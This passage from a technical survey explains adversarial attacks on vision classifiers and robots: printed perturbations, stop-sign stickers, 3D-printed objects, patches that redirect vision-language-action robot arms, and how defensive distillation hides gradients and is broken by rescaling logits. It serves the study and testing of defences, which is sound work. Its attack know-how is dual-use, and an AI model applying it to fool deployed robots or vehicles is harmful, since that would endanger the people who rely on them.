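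Their defence uses activations from three layers instead of one. An RBF SVM on each layer scores every class, and another RBF SVM combines these into a final score per class. If the highest final score does not exceed a threshold, the system rejects the image. The SVMs learn only from ordinary images, whereas many trained detectors also need adversarial examples.

The researchers tested the system on MNIST and CIFAR-10, with 10,000 training images and 1,000 test images in each of five runs. They set the threshold so that the system rejected 10% of clean images, which means a household robot with this setting would reject one ordinary object in ten.

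They also designed an adaptive attack that lowers the score of the correct class and raises that of the highest-scoring wrong class, excluding rejection, to find an image that the system will accept and mislabel. Under this attack, the three-layer system did slightly better than the iCub rule, and both did better than a network with no defence. Both failed to detect the adversarial examples when the perturbations were larger.

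The scoring matters when reading these curves. A rejected image counts as an error if it is clean and as a success if it is manipulated. An image that the system always rejects, manipulated or not, therefore lowers accuracy at a budget of zero and raises it at every budget above zero, even though the system behaves the same way throughout. If the iCub study used the same scoring, this explains part of the rise in accuracy at small budgets.

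The defence did much worse in a later re-test. In *Indicators of Attack Failure*, Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021), a team that included four of the defence's developers, attacked it again on 100 images. The system's accuracy was 75% under the original attack settings, but fell to 3% when the attack used more steps and a search that avoided getting stuck in the rejection region.

Two simple checks would have revealed the problem. The loss was still improving noticeably for all 100 images when the original attack stopped. When the researchers removed the limit on the perturbation for ten images, the attack failed on all ten. Evasion is always possible without a limit, so this failure must come from the search. Sotgiu and colleagues had themselves warned that if accuracy stays above zero at very large budgets, the attack may be failing to find good adversarial examples.

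The toy classifier suggests why the search gets stuck. At z = 10, both scores are almost exactly −0.3 and barely change when z changes slightly, so the gradient is close to zero. This is a form of gradient masking.

Standard attacks don't reliably get around it. Of the two versions of PGD in AutoAttack, one reduced accuracy to 2% and the other only to 20%. Pintor and colleagues found that the second version's loss fails when all the scores are nearly equal, which happens far from the training data. The iCub rule uses the same kind of score, so its published curves probably overstate its robustness too.

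### Printing an image and photographing it

In the attacks described so far, the attacker can set every pixel of the image. Someone who wants to fool a robot in a kitchen usually has to change the physical object that the camera photographs.

The iCub study simulates this. Melis and colleagues let the attack change only the pixels of the label on a detergent bottle, as a sticker would, and found a perturbation that made the classifier misidentify the bottle. It was easier to see than one spread over the whole image. They did not print the sticker or show a doctored bottle to the robot. They expected real stickers to work because they read earlier research as showing that the artefacts of printing and photographing an image were irrelevant.

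That research, *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016), actually found that these artefacts mattered a great deal. The researchers printed adversarial examples on an office printer and photographed them with a phone held roughly straight in front of the page, in normal indoor light. Software used codes in the corners of each page to straighten the photo and cut out every image precisely. Each test used 102 randomly chosen ImageNet photographs.

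The table gives the results for changes of up to 16 brightness levels out of 255. The last column gives the destruction rate, which is the share of successful adversarial examples that the classifier labelled correctly after they were printed and photographed.

| Attack | Accuracy on the files | Accuracy on the photos | Destruction rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign | 36.3% | 36.4% | 12.5% |
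| Iterative gradient sign | 28.4% | 49.0% | 40.4% |
| Iterative, aimed at the least likely class | 1.0% | 60.0% | 72.2% |

The ranking of the attacks is reversed on the photos, where the attack that did best on the files did worst and the crude one-step attack lost little of its effect. Kurakin and colleagues attribute this to the iterative attacks' finer patterns, which depend on exact relations between pixels that a printer and camera easily disturb. In separate tests on 1,000 images, changes in brightness and contrast had little effect on the adversarial examples, but blur, noise and JPEG compression stopped up to 80–90% of those made by iterative attacks from fooling the classifier.

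An attacker who picks the images that work best on a computer won't always do better through a camera. The researchers repeated the test with images that the classifier had mislabelled with a probability of at least 0.8. This helped the attacker with the fast method, lowering accuracy on the photos to 5.1%, but with the iterative method the destruction rate rose from 40.4% to 60.0%. A tester should therefore not use the classifier's confidence on a stored file to predict how it will classify the same image through the camera.

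### The objection from distance and angle

Holding a phone straight in front of a page is an easy test for an attack. Lu, Sibai and colleagues (July 2017) argued in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* that the attack fails when a moving camera sees an object from many distances and angles. They worked with YOLO, an object detector, which finds objects in a whole scene and draws a box around each, whereas a classifier only names what is in a cropped image.

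They computed adversarial versions of 100 pictures of stop signs, printed them on A4 paper and photographed them from two distances. The table shows how often YOLO found the sign. L-BFGS is the search method of Szegedy and colleagues.

| Printed sign | At 0.5 m | At 1.5 m |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 65% | 28% |
| Fast gradient sign | 57% | 29% |
| Iterative gradient sign | 29% | 27% |
| L-BFGS | 34% | 33% |

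From half a metre away, the iterative attack cut the detection rate by more than half, but from one and a half metres none of the attacks made any difference. The researchers also attached printed signs to a real stop sign and drove towards it with a camera behind the windscreen. The detector misclassified one altered sign as a sports ball in two frames and recognised it in all the others. The researchers argued that a car could simply take a majority vote over recent frames.

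The experiment supports a weaker claim than the paper's title makes. At 1.5 m, YOLO missed 72% of the unaltered signs, so an attack could cause few additional misses. Greater distance also did not always weaken an attack. The team made another 30 altered signs to fool a separate traffic-sign classifier. YOLO detected 47% of those made with the fast gradient sign method at 0.5 m but only 7% at 1.5 m, compared with 30% of unaltered signs at that distance. The team concluded that a perturbation works best at a particular distance. They also acknowledged that much of their attack on YOLO targeted outputs unrelated to the stop sign.

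Most importantly, they had computed every perturbation for a single view. They ended by asking whether an adversarial example could work from many or most views.

### Objects that fool a classifier from many views

Within weeks, two groups had an answer, at least for classifiers. An ordinary attack raises the target class's probability for one image. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, instead raised its average probability over many randomly generated views of the same image or object, with different rotations, lighting and camera noise. A pattern that works in only one view adds little to this average, so the search favours patterns that work in most views.

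They tested this in three stages:

| Test | Views per example | Share of views with the target label |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 flat images, simulated | 1,000 | 96.4% |
| 200 combinations of 3D object and target, simulated | 100 | 83.4% |
| 3D-printed turtle, target "rifle" | 100 photos | 82% |
| 3D-printed baseball, target "espresso" | 100 photos | 59% |

The classifier gave the correct label in 2% of the photos of the turtle and 10% of those of the baseball. It labelled unaltered prints of both objects correctly every time. Many of the wrong labels that didn't match the target were close to it, such as "revolver" for the turtle or "coffee" for the baseball.

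This proves that such objects exist, but only two of them were physical. The greatest camera distance in the simulated views was also only 1.2 times the smallest, whereas Lu and colleagues had tripled the distance. Athalye and colleagues found that covering a wider range of views generally requires a larger perturbation. Variation in distance and angle therefore protects a robot to some extent, because it forces the attacker to make more visible changes.

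The second group, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues, put posters and black-and-white stickers on ordinary full-size stop signs (*Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, 2017). They had full access to two road-sign classifiers, which were 91% and 95.7% accurate on their test sets. They photographed each sign from 15 positions, 5 to 40 feet (1.5 to 12 m) away and at angles of up to 60 degrees. They then filmed signs from a car approaching at up to 20 miles an hour and classified every tenth frame.

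| Change to the stop sign | Classifier | Target label, 15 positions | Target label, frames from the car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poster over the whole sign | US signs | 100% | 100% |
| Stickers like abstract art | US signs | 100% | 84.8% |
| Stickers like graffiti | US signs | 66.7% | – |
| Stickers like abstract art | German signs, US stop sign | 80% | 87.5% |

The target class was a speed-limit sign. All five failures of the graffiti stickers came from 10 feet or closer, so here the attack was weaker at close range. Even successful attacks sometimes had a small margin. From 5 feet away and 45 degrees to the side, the US classifier gave the sign with the art stickers a probability of 0.37 for the speed limit and 0.31 for "stop".

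The proposed vote over frames corrects errors that affect a minority of frames. If 84.8% of the frames have the same wrong label, a majority vote will return that label. *Weighted Average Precision* (2020) later concluded, similarly, that tracking objects from frame to frame in self-driving cars makes attacks harder, but that carefully made adversarial examples still succeed.

The study's most relevant result for a household robot is probably that an ImageNet classifier labelled a coffee mug with a sticker on it "cash machine" from 10 of 14 positions between 8 and 32 inches away (20 to 81 cm). It output "pitcher" from the other four, so it never recognised the mug. It also labelled a microwave with a sticker "phone" from 9 of 10 positions.

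### Does fooling a classifier mean fooling a detector?

Eykholt and colleagues had cropped the signs by hand before classifying them. In *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (October 2017), Lu, Sibai and colleagues ran two detectors, YOLO and Faster R-CNN, on the same pictures and videos. Both detected the altered signs about as well as real ones.

They gave several reasons why the hand-cropped test might be too easy for an attacker. Cropping tightly and resizing to 32 × 32 pixels removes most of the effect of distance and some of the effect of angle. An object detector's boxes are imprecise, so the pattern appears in a slightly different place each time. The detector also processes more pixels and more of the surroundings.

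The criticism is fair, but the test was lenient in another way, because the stickers had been made for different networks. It measured only whether they transferred to detectors, not what an attack designed for a detector would achieve. When Eykholt and colleagues repeated their own test with looser, partly random crops, the art stickers still produced the target label in 70% of cases for one classifier and 60% for the other. Counting any wrong label, the rates were 90% and 100%.

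Two months later, three of the four critics fooled a detector themselves. Lu, Sibai and Fabry (2017), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors*, computed patterns for a whole stop sign from videos taken at different distances. When they inserted these patterns into other frames digitally, Faster R-CNN almost always missed the sign. They then printed three of the patterns, stuck them to a real sign and drove past:

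| Printed pattern | Altered sign detected | Unaltered sign nearby detected |
|---|---|---|
| Pattern 1 | 121 of 185 frames (65%) | 109 of 187 (58%) |
| Pattern 2 | 86 of 201 (43%) | 77 of 159 (48%) |
| Pattern 3, the most extreme | 78 of 209 (37%) | 151 of 205 (74%) |

Only the most extreme pattern clearly worked on the road, although all three had worked digitally. The comparison slightly favours the detector, because the unaltered sign was smaller and so harder to find. The results also depended heavily on conditions. The detector missed a bright print of pattern 3 in 34 of 35 frames when there were trees behind it, but found the same print in 22 of 24 frames when it was up close against the sky.

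The researchers also tried to limit the pattern to a small part of the sign, as a sticker would, but this worked only occasionally. To remove the perturbations, they shrank and re-enlarged the image. This restored detection in all ten cases where the perturbation was tiny and made for a single picture, but hardly helped against patterns made for many views. The researchers suspect that tiny perturbations work by adding up many small numerical effects, which any processing disturbs, while the network recognises the large ones as patterns in their own right.

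By the end of 2017, the two sides disagreed less than the titles of their papers suggest. Perturbations computed for one view rarely work once the camera moves. Computing them for many views can fix this, but the resulting perturbations are visible, and they worked on detectors only in some conditions. An attacker may not need to touch the object, since *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019) describes an inconspicuous dotted sticker that goes on the camera instead.

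The iCub is more like the classifiers in these experiments than the object detectors, because it cuts out the object and then classifies the crop. It crops automatically, so the results with looser crops are the better guide. It also views objects at arm's length, so an attack has to work over a smaller range of distances than on a road. A tester therefore can't assume that attacks will fail through the robot's camera.

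### Patches against vision-language-action models

Many newer robots use a vision-language-action model (VLA) instead of a separate classifier. The VLA takes camera images and an instruction such as "put the cup in the cupboard", and outputs the robot's movements directly. Attacks on a VLA therefore try to change the movements rather than a label, usually with a patch, a printed square placed in the camera's view. Since late 2025, researchers have mainly studied how little such an attacker needs to know.

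Xu, Koh and colleagues (2025), in *Model-agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models*, developed an attack that does not require knowing the model's architecture or the type of robot arm. It targets the VLA's internal representations, which are the counterpart to the iCub's activations, by moving the image's representation away from that of the clean image and disrupting its match with the instruction. The attack substantially raised the failure rate on LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks for robot arms, and their proposed defence lowered it.

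A patch that an attacker has to redesign for every scene has little practical use. *When Robots Obey the Patch* (2025) therefore looks for a single patch of limited size that works at different times, from different viewpoints and in different scenes. The idea is the same as averaging over many views of a turtle, except that the average covers whole tasks.

Earlier attacks also assumed that the attacker could watch the robot's entire run. In *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) let the attacker watch only the first part and kept the patch fixed for the rest. The patch still significantly reduced the share of tasks completed, both in simulation and on a real robot.

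The attacker in *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) tries to make the robot perform a particular movement, the equivalent of a targeted attack on a classifier. The attacker can place one patch in view but can't alter the model, its training data, the robot's state or the instruction. The attack has a white-box version and a black-box version, in which the attacker sees only the predicted movements. The patches look natural, so a person may not notice them.

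*One Patch, Many Policies* (November 2026) describes a patch that also lets the attacker choose which object in the scene the robot mishandles. The patch doesn't have to cover that object's surface. The researchers tested it on four sets of tasks and five robot control models. It transferred to models the attacker had no access to, so keeping a VLA's weights secret is not a sufficient defence.

### Why a real robot is harder to attack and to test

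In a simulator, software can paste the patch into every image with exactly the intended colours. On a real robot, printing, lighting and camera noise alter the patch, and these same effects made many of the adversarial examples on paper fail. The arm may also cover part of the patch. If the robot has two cameras, the patch has to work from both positions at once. *One Patch, Many Policies* addresses some of these problems by modelling perspective and hidden parts of the patch for two camera views.

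Testing a moving robot is harder than testing on photographs of a stop sign, because each of the robot's actions changes what its camera sees next. An early error can grow by leaving the arm in a position from which the task is harder. Wang and colleagues designed their patch to make errors build up in this way. The arm may also turn the camera away from the patch and recover. The tester therefore has to let the robot carry out whole tasks, rather than only measure the error in single frames.

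Tests on a real robot are slow because someone usually has to put the objects back after every run, and small samples are hard to interpret. If a robot completes nine of ten tasks without a patch and six of ten with one, the difference could easily be chance. The comparison should also include an ordinary printed picture of the same size in the same place. A robot may fail because something unfamiliar is on the table, so only the extra failures with the adversarial patch, compared with the ordinary picture, are due to the patch's pattern.

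## Training a classifier by defensive distillation

Distillation started as a way to make networks smaller. A large network, the teacher, labels the training images with its own probabilities, and a smaller network, the student, learns to reproduce them. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, argue that these probabilities contain information that a plain label leaves out. A network may give a picture of a BMW only a tiny chance of being a garbage truck, but that chance is still many times higher than its chance of being a carrot. In their MNIST test, a large network made 67 errors, and a smaller one trained in the ordinary way made 146. When the smaller network also had to match the large one's probabilities, it made 74.

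Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, used the same technique for a different purpose, to make the network's label harder to change. They called this defensive distillation. Their student has the same shape as its teacher, so it is no smaller. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (2026) uses the similar term "distillation defense" to mean ways of stopping competitors from copying a model by training on its outputs.

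### Soft labels and temperature

An ordinary training label is a hard label, with a 1 for the correct class and a 0 for every other class. A soft label consists of the probabilities that a network outputs for an image. Soft labels from a well-trained network are often almost identical to hard ones. Hinton and colleagues give the example of a handwritten 2 with a probability of one in a million of being a 3 and one in a billion of being a 7. The difference shows that this 2 looks more like a 3 than a 7, but probabilities this small have almost no influence on training.

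Dividing the logits by a temperature T before applying softmax makes the differences usable:

probability of class i = e^(zᵢ/T) / (e^(z₁/T) + e^(z₂/T) + … )

The picture of a cup from the earlier example had logits of 4, 2 and 1. At T = 20 these become 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05, and the probabilities come out nearly equal:

| | Cup | Plate | Detergent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Hard label | 1 | 0 | 0 |
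| Soft label at T = 1 | 0.844 | 0.114 | 0.042 |
| Soft label at T = 20 | 0.362 | 0.327 | 0.311 |

As T grows, every probability approaches 1/N, where N is the number of classes.

### The training procedure

Defensive distillation has four steps:

1. Train the teacher on the images and their hard labels, with the softmax at a high temperature T.
2. Run the teacher on every training image, still at temperature T, and replace the image's hard label with the teacher's probabilities.
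3. Train a student of the same shape on the relabelled images, also at temperature T.
4. Set the student's temperature to 1 and use it as the robot's classifier. The robot does not need the teacher.

In step 3, the student minimises the cross-entropy between the soft label and its own output, which is

−(teacher's probability of class 1 · log of student's probability of class 1 + the same for every other class)

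With a hard label, only the correct class contributes to this sum, and the loss keeps falling as the network pushes that class's probability towards 1. With a soft label, the loss is lowest when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's. Papernot and colleagues argue that hard labels force a network to be overconfident about ambiguous images. If a 7 is so badly written that it looks like a 1, a soft label of 0.6 for "7" and 0.4 for "1" describes it better than a hard label.

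A student that learned its soft labels perfectly would behave exactly like its teacher and have the same weaknesses. Papernot and colleagues acknowledge this, but they argue that real training only approximates the best solution, and they report that in practice the student resisted attacks better than the teacher did.

They also give an argument from learning theory. A training method generalises well to new images if it fits the training data and replacing one training example barely changes the result. At a high temperature, replacing one example barely changes the soft labels. They say that this doesn't prove that a distilled network generalises better. Part of this stability is trivial, since at a very high temperature all soft labels are close to 1/N whatever the training data.

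### Why a high temperature lowers the sensitivity

The attacks described earlier rely on the rate at which the outputs change with the pixels. To see how T affects this rate, write Fᵢ for the probability of class i and x for the value of one pixel. The logarithm of the softmax formula is

log Fᵢ = zᵢ/T − log(e^(z₁/T) + e^(z₂/T) + … )

Differentiating both terms with respect to x gives each a factor of 1/T. Multiplying the result by Fᵢ then gives the rate for the probability itself:

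∂Fᵢ/∂x = (1/T) · Fᵢ · Σⱼ Fⱼ · (∂zᵢ/∂x − ∂zⱼ/∂x)

Suppose brightening one pixel of the cup picture raises the logit for "plate" at a rate of 1 and leaves the other two logits alone. The probability of "cup" then changes at a rate of −(1/T) · F(cup) · F(plate). At T = 1 this is −0.844 × 0.114, or about −0.096. At T = 20 it is −0.362 × 0.327 / 20, or about −0.006. The same change to the pixel has about one sixteenth of the effect at T = 20.

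The reduction is not exactly twentyfold, because the probabilities also depend on T. Since Fᵢ(1 − Fᵢ) is never more than 1/4, the rate can't exceed 1/(4T) times the largest difference between the rates of two logits, and this upper limit does fall exactly as 1/T.

Raising T with fixed logits can make the output more sensitive when the network is very confident about an image. If the logit for "cup" were 12 instead of 4, the rate would be about −0.00005 at T = 1 and −0.006 at T = 20. Papernot and colleagues' stronger claim, that raising T with fixed logits reduces the rate for every class and pixel, is therefore false for such images.

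A bigger gap in the argument is that the student runs at T = 1, where the rate would return to −0.096 if the logits were still 4, 2 and 1. Papernot and colleagues reply that resetting the temperature only makes the probabilities more clear-cut, without changing the weights or the order of the classes. They think training at a high temperature encodes the lower sensitivity in the weights, so it persists after T returns to 1. They describe this as an intuition that fits their experiments but needs further formal analysis.

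The derivation is inconclusive because it holds the logits fixed, and training can change them. Carlini and Wagner later found that the logits of a distilled network grow by a factor of roughly T.

### The 2015 experiments

Papernot and colleagues tested the defence on MNIST and CIFAR-10, using a nine-layer network for each. Without distillation, the networks correctly labelled 99.51% of the MNIST test images and 80.95% of the CIFAR-10 test images. These results were comparable to the best of the time for networks trained without altered copies of the images.

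They attacked with JSMA, the saliency-map attack. For each of 100 images from each dataset, they tried to make the network assign the image to each of the nine other classes, for a total of 900 attempts per network. An attempt failed if it had to change more than 112 values, which is one seventh of the pixels in an MNIST digit but less than 4% of the colour values in a CIFAR-10 picture.

| Distillation temperature | Successful attacks, CIFAR-10 | Successful attacks, MNIST |
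|---|---|---|
| No distillation | 87.89% | 95.89% |
| 1 | 92.78% | 91% |
| 2 | 87.67% | 82.23% |
| 5 | 67% | 24.67% |
| 10 | 47.56% | 6.78% |
| 20 | 18.23% | 1.34% |
| 30 | 13.23% | 1.44% |
| 40 | 9.34% | 0.45% |
| 50 | 6.23% | 1.45% |
| 100 | 5.11% | 0.45% |

On MNIST, the number of successful attacks fell from 863 out of 900 to 4 at T = 100. Results at temperatures of 20 and above differ too little to rank them, since a success rate of 1.45% is only 13 attacks. On CIFAR-10, the success rate kept falling up to T = 100, but more and more slowly.

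The defence had little effect on accuracy. At T = 20, the MNIST network's accuracy fell from 99.51% to 99.05%, though this small drop nearly doubled its errors on the 10,000 test digits, from 49 to 95. The CIFAR-10 network's accuracy rose from 80.95% to 81.39%. Over all the temperatures, the largest losses were just under 1.3 percentage points on MNIST and about 1.4 on CIFAR-10.

Papernot and colleagues also measured the average share of values JSMA had to change. It rose from 1.55% to 14.08% on MNIST and from 0.39% to 2.57% on CIFAR-10. They interpret this as a gain in robustness, which they define as the average size of the smallest perturbation that changes the label. But JSMA doesn't find the smallest perturbation, so these figures are only upper bounds on robustness. The MNIST figure is also suspiciously close to 14.3%, the maximum share the attack was allowed to change in the main experiment.

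Their most striking measurement concerns the gradients. For each of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, they computed the average size of the gradients that an attacker would use:

| Average gradient size | Images, no distillation | Images, distillation at T = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Above 0.001 | 4,763 | 172 |
| Below 10⁻⁴⁰ | 8 | 7,908 |

Papernot and colleagues summarise this as a reduction by a factor of more than 10³⁰ and take it as evidence that the network has become smoother. Their derivation cannot explain such a large reduction, since a factor of 1/T would make the gradients only 100 times smaller. Their software stored numbers in a 32-bit format, whose smallest value at full precision is about 10⁻³⁸, so a gradient below 10⁻⁴⁰ is practically zero. Gradients this small may indicate gradient masking rather than a smoother network.

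The average probability that the CIFAR-10 network gave to the correct label, counting each wrong answer as zero, rose from 71.85% at a distillation temperature of 1 to 81.06% at 20. Since the network at T = 20 was right 81.39% of the time, it must have given its correct answers an average probability of over 99%. Once the temperature was back at 1, then, this network was almost certain of its correct answers, on average, even though soft labels should make a network less overconfident. A robot that asks its owner for help when the highest probability is low would therefore rarely ask about an object it can recognise.

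A follow-up by Papernot and McDaniel (2016), *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation*, extended the test to the fast gradient sign method. Before distillation, the attack succeeded on 88.03% of the MNIST test images with ε = 0.3. After distillation at a temperature of 100, it succeeded on less than 1.5%. The two attacks make very different perturbations, but both depend on the network's gradients.

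Papernot and colleagues noted in 2015 that the defence might still be vulnerable to other attacks, such as the L-BFGS search. They argued, too optimistically, that it wouldn't start an arms race, because it was unclear how attackers could make use of knowing about it. *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey of attacks on systems that learn by trial and error, still lists defensive distillation among the defences but cites Carlini's work as evidence that it isn't enough on its own.

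### Is it the soft labels or the temperature?

The teacher's knowledge of which classes look alike does not seem to protect the student, although the method's name and much of the reasoning behind it suggest that it does. At T = 1 in the table, the student still learned from its teacher's probabilities, but at least 91% of the attacks succeeded on each dataset.

Papernot and colleagues also trained an MNIST network on artificial soft labels, with 0.9 for the correct class and the same small value for every other class. The attack still succeeded 86% of the time. They concluded that the relative probabilities of the wrong classes matter, because the artificial labels don't contain them. But they don't mention using a high temperature for this network, so the temperature could also explain the difference.

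A later experiment left out the teacher altogether. Xuan, Yang and Li (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Temperature Scaling in Softmax*, trained networks on ordinary hard labels at different temperatures and then tested them at T = 1. They attacked with an untargeted, 20-step version of PGD and an L-infinity budget of 8/255. The results for a CIFAR-10 network with 50 layers look much like those of 2015:

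| Training temperature | Accuracy, clean images | Accuracy under untargeted PGD |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.26% | 0% |
| 10 | 95.41% | 0.56% |
| 30 | 95.26% | 91.09% |
| 50 | 94.92% | 93.04% |
| 100 | 95.05% | 94.29% |

So a high temperature can stop a gradient attack without soft labels or a second network. The networks and attacks differ from those of 2015, so the teacher may still have contributed to the earlier results. But tests of defensive distillation should include a network trained once, on hard labels, at the same temperature, which the 2015 table doesn't have.

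Xuan and colleagues think the attack fails because a network trained at a high temperature places each image about equally far from all the wrong classes, so an untargeted attack pulls the image in all these directions at once. The gradient is also small. A targeted attack follows a single direction, and they report that the networks have no robustness against it. An attacker who wants the household robot to label the detergent "cup" would therefore do better than one who would accept any wrong label.

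### Choosing the temperature

A higher temperature made the 2015 attacks less successful, but only up to a point. Papernot and colleagues suggest that the benefit levels off once the probabilities are so close to 1/N that raising the temperature further can hardly make them more equal. They checked this on CIFAR-10, where 1/N is 0.1. The highest probability for an image averaged 0.72 at T = 1, 0.14 at T = 20 and 0.11 at T = 40.

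A high temperature makes the soft labels less informative. In the cup example, "plate" leads "detergent" by 0.072 at T = 1 but by only 0.016 at T = 20. Small networks may be more sensitive to this. In Hinton and colleagues' MNIST experiments, all temperatures above 8 worked about equally well for students with at least 300 units in each of their two hidden layers, but students with 30 units per layer did best at temperatures between 2.5 and 4.

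No formula gives the right temperature, so the defender has to train networks at several temperatures and compare their accuracy and resistance to attack. Papernot and colleagues suggest T = 20 for their MNIST network. On CIFAR-10, 18.23% of attacks still succeeded at T = 20, so a higher temperature looks better there. A robot that classifies 28 household objects would need its own tests, because both the number of classes and the size of the logits affect how even the probabilities are. The reliability of the comparison also depends on the attack used. If a high temperature merely hides the gradients, a tester who relies on JSMA will choose the temperature that hides them best.

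### The cost in training and on the robot

Papernot and McDaniel (2017) write in *Extending Defensive Distillation* that the method's most appealing aspect is that the defender doesn't have to generate adversarial examples. This makes the defence less dependent on a particular attack. Defensive distillation also takes less time than adversarial training, which has to attack the network throughout training. Shafahi, Xu and colleagues (2019) say in *Adversarial Training for Free!* that adversarial training takes 3 to 30 times as long as ordinary training. On CIFAR-10, their network took 780 minutes to train normally and 5,418 minutes with seven-step PGD. Defensive distillation trains two networks of the same size, so it should take roughly twice as long as ordinary training.

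That advantage disappeared when Shafahi and colleagues reused the gradients that training already computes to make adversarial examples with little extra computation. Their version of adversarial training took 785 minutes and kept about 46% accuracy under PGD, much the same as the slow version. It would therefore take about half as long as defensive distillation. However, it lowered accuracy on clean images from 95% to 86%, a much larger loss than Papernot and colleagues reported for distillation.

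The other advantage is that the defence needs no extra memory or computing time once the robot is running, because the student has as many weights as an undefended network and does the same calculations for each image. A detector needs both, and *Offload or Overload* (Pohland, Foukas and colleagues, 2026) shows that robots often have little to spare. A small onboard computer with 32 GB of memory couldn't hold all the models that a robot needs to move around and handle objects, and a larger one drained the battery up to 160% faster. Sending the images to a remote computer added delay, and a delay of a few tens of milliseconds could lower the accuracy of the robot's manipulation by more than 10%.

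Some robots cannot use defensive distillation. The method requires a classifier that ends in a softmax or something similar, and Papernot and colleagues say that extending it beyond classification would require a substitute for the probability vectors. The iCub's SVMs have no temperature to raise. Its owner could distil the ImageNet network that supplies their inputs, but those inputs are activations from before the softmax, so the 1/T argument would not apply. A robot that learns new objects at home would also have to retrain both teacher and student for each new class, which is too much work for the iCub's computer.

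## Testing a distilled classifier

A distilled network's logits grow with the temperature T because the softmax divides them by T during training. At T = 100, the teacher can push the probability of the correct class towards 1 by making its logits about 100 times larger, and the student has to do the same to match the teacher's probabilities. When the temperature is set back to 1, the softmax uses these large logits without scaling them down.

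Carlini and Wagner summed the absolute values of the logits for each MNIST image. The average sum was 5.8 for an ordinary network and 482 for one distilled at temperature T = 100, which is 83 times as large.

### Why the gradient disappears

Suppose an ordinary network shown a picture of a cup outputs logits of 5 for "cup", 2 for "plate" and 0 for "detergent", and a distilled network outputs logits exactly 100 times as large. The last column shows the result when an attacker divides the distilled network's logits by 100 before applying softmax.

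| | Ordinary network | Distilled network at T = 1 | Distilled network, logits divided by 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logits | 5, 2, 0 | 500, 200, 0 | 5, 2, 0 |
| Label | cup | cup | cup |
| Probability of "cup" | 0.947 | 1 | 0.947 |
| Probability of "plate" | 0.047 | 5 × 10⁻¹³¹ | 0.047 |
| Probability of "detergent" | 0.006 | 7 × 10⁻²¹⁸ | 0.006 |

The smallest positive number that the usual 32-bit format can hold is about 10⁻⁴⁵, so the software stores both small probabilities in the middle column as zero. The loss changes with the correct class's logit at a rate equal to that class's probability minus 1, and with each other logit at a rate equal to that class's probability. In the ordinary network the three rates are −0.053, 0.047 and 0.006, and in the distilled one they are all zero. The chain rule multiplies these rates by the rates at which the logits change with the pixels, so the distilled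 network's gradient for the pixels is zero too. The fast gradient sign method then adds nothing to the image, because the sign of zero is zero.

Rounding of this kind also explains the near-zero gradients that Papernot and colleagues measured.

Distillation does not move the boundary between the classes further away. In the ordinary network, the logit for "cup" is 3 higher than the logit for "plate". If brightening some pixels narrows this gap by 10 per unit of change, a change of 0.3 reaches the boundary. The distilled network's gap is 300, but its logits are 100 times as steep, so the gap narrows by 1,000 per unit and the same change is enough. The distilled network's probabilities stay flat over most of that distance and then change suddenly at the boundary.

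Dividing the logits by the distillation temperature T before the softmax restores the gradient. The attacker doesn't need to know T exactly, since any divisor that returns the logits to an ordinary size will work. The Carlini-Wagner attack avoids the problem because its objective uses the logits instead of the softmax output.

### Carlini and Wagner's attacks

The first attack to break defensive distillation was JSMA with a small change. The defence had been very effective against the original attack, which has two versions. *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) explains why both fail. The version that uses probabilities, which the defenders had run, fails because of the rounding. The version that uses logits avoids the rounding but treats a change in any logit as equally important. If the lowest logit rises from −100 to −90, that class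 still has no chance of being chosen, whereas a fall in the highest from 10 to 0 can change the label. JSMA may therefore reject a useful pixel because it also raises the logit of a class that has no chance, and larger logits make this problem worse.

Carlini and Wagner's version of the attack divides the logits by T, uses the resulting probabilities and picks one pixel at a time instead of a pair. On MNIST at T = 100, it succeeded in 96.4% of attempts, compared with 0.45% for the original attack, and changed 36.4 pixels on average. Against a network without distillation, the same attack succeeded in 86% and changed 45 pixels. Carlini and Wagner admit that this comparison is a little unfair, since they had adapted the attack to distilled networks.

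The fuller test, in their later paper, used the attacks they had designed for each norm. They rebuilt the 2015 networks, distilled them at T = 100 and aimed at randomly chosen wrong labels. Every attack succeeded on every image, with or without distillation, so only the size of the perturbation could differ:

| Dataset | Norm | Average size, ordinary network | Average size, distilled network |
|---|---|---|---|
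| MNIST | L0 | 16 | 19 |
| MNIST | L2 | 1.76 | 2.2 |
| MNIST | L-infinity | 0.16 | 0.18 |
| CIFAR-10 | L0 | 13 | 15 |
| CIFAR-10 | L2 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| CIFAR-10 | L-infinity | 0.013 | 0.023 |

Carlini and Wagner conclude that distillation adds almost no value. That is slightly harsh for CIFAR-10, where the attacker needed a change about 80% larger by two of the norms. But the larger change is still tiny. It has an L2 norm of 0.60, which, if spread evenly over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 picture, moves each value by about 2.8 brightness levels out of 255, compared with 1.5 for the ordinary network.

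They also repeated the defenders' temperature experiment, training MNIST networks at values of T from 1 to 100. JSMA again succeeded less often as T rose. The average distance from the original images that their own L2 attack needed had a correlation of −0.05 with temperature, which is practically none. A higher temperature made JSMA, the weaker attack, fail more often without moving the adversarial examples any further from the originals.

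Finally, Carlini and Wagner attacked a distilled network without using its gradients. They made adversarial examples for an ordinary MNIST network and tried them on a second network, raising the confidence setting κ to increase the target class's lead. The share that transferred to another ordinary network rose steadily with κ and came close to 100% at κ = 20, while the share that transferred to a distilled network reached 100% only at κ = 40. Distillation therefore made transfer somewhat harder, but an attacker could overcome this with a larger perturbation. Carlini and Wagner argue that any real defence has to stop transfer, because otherwise an attacker can make the examples on an undefended network.

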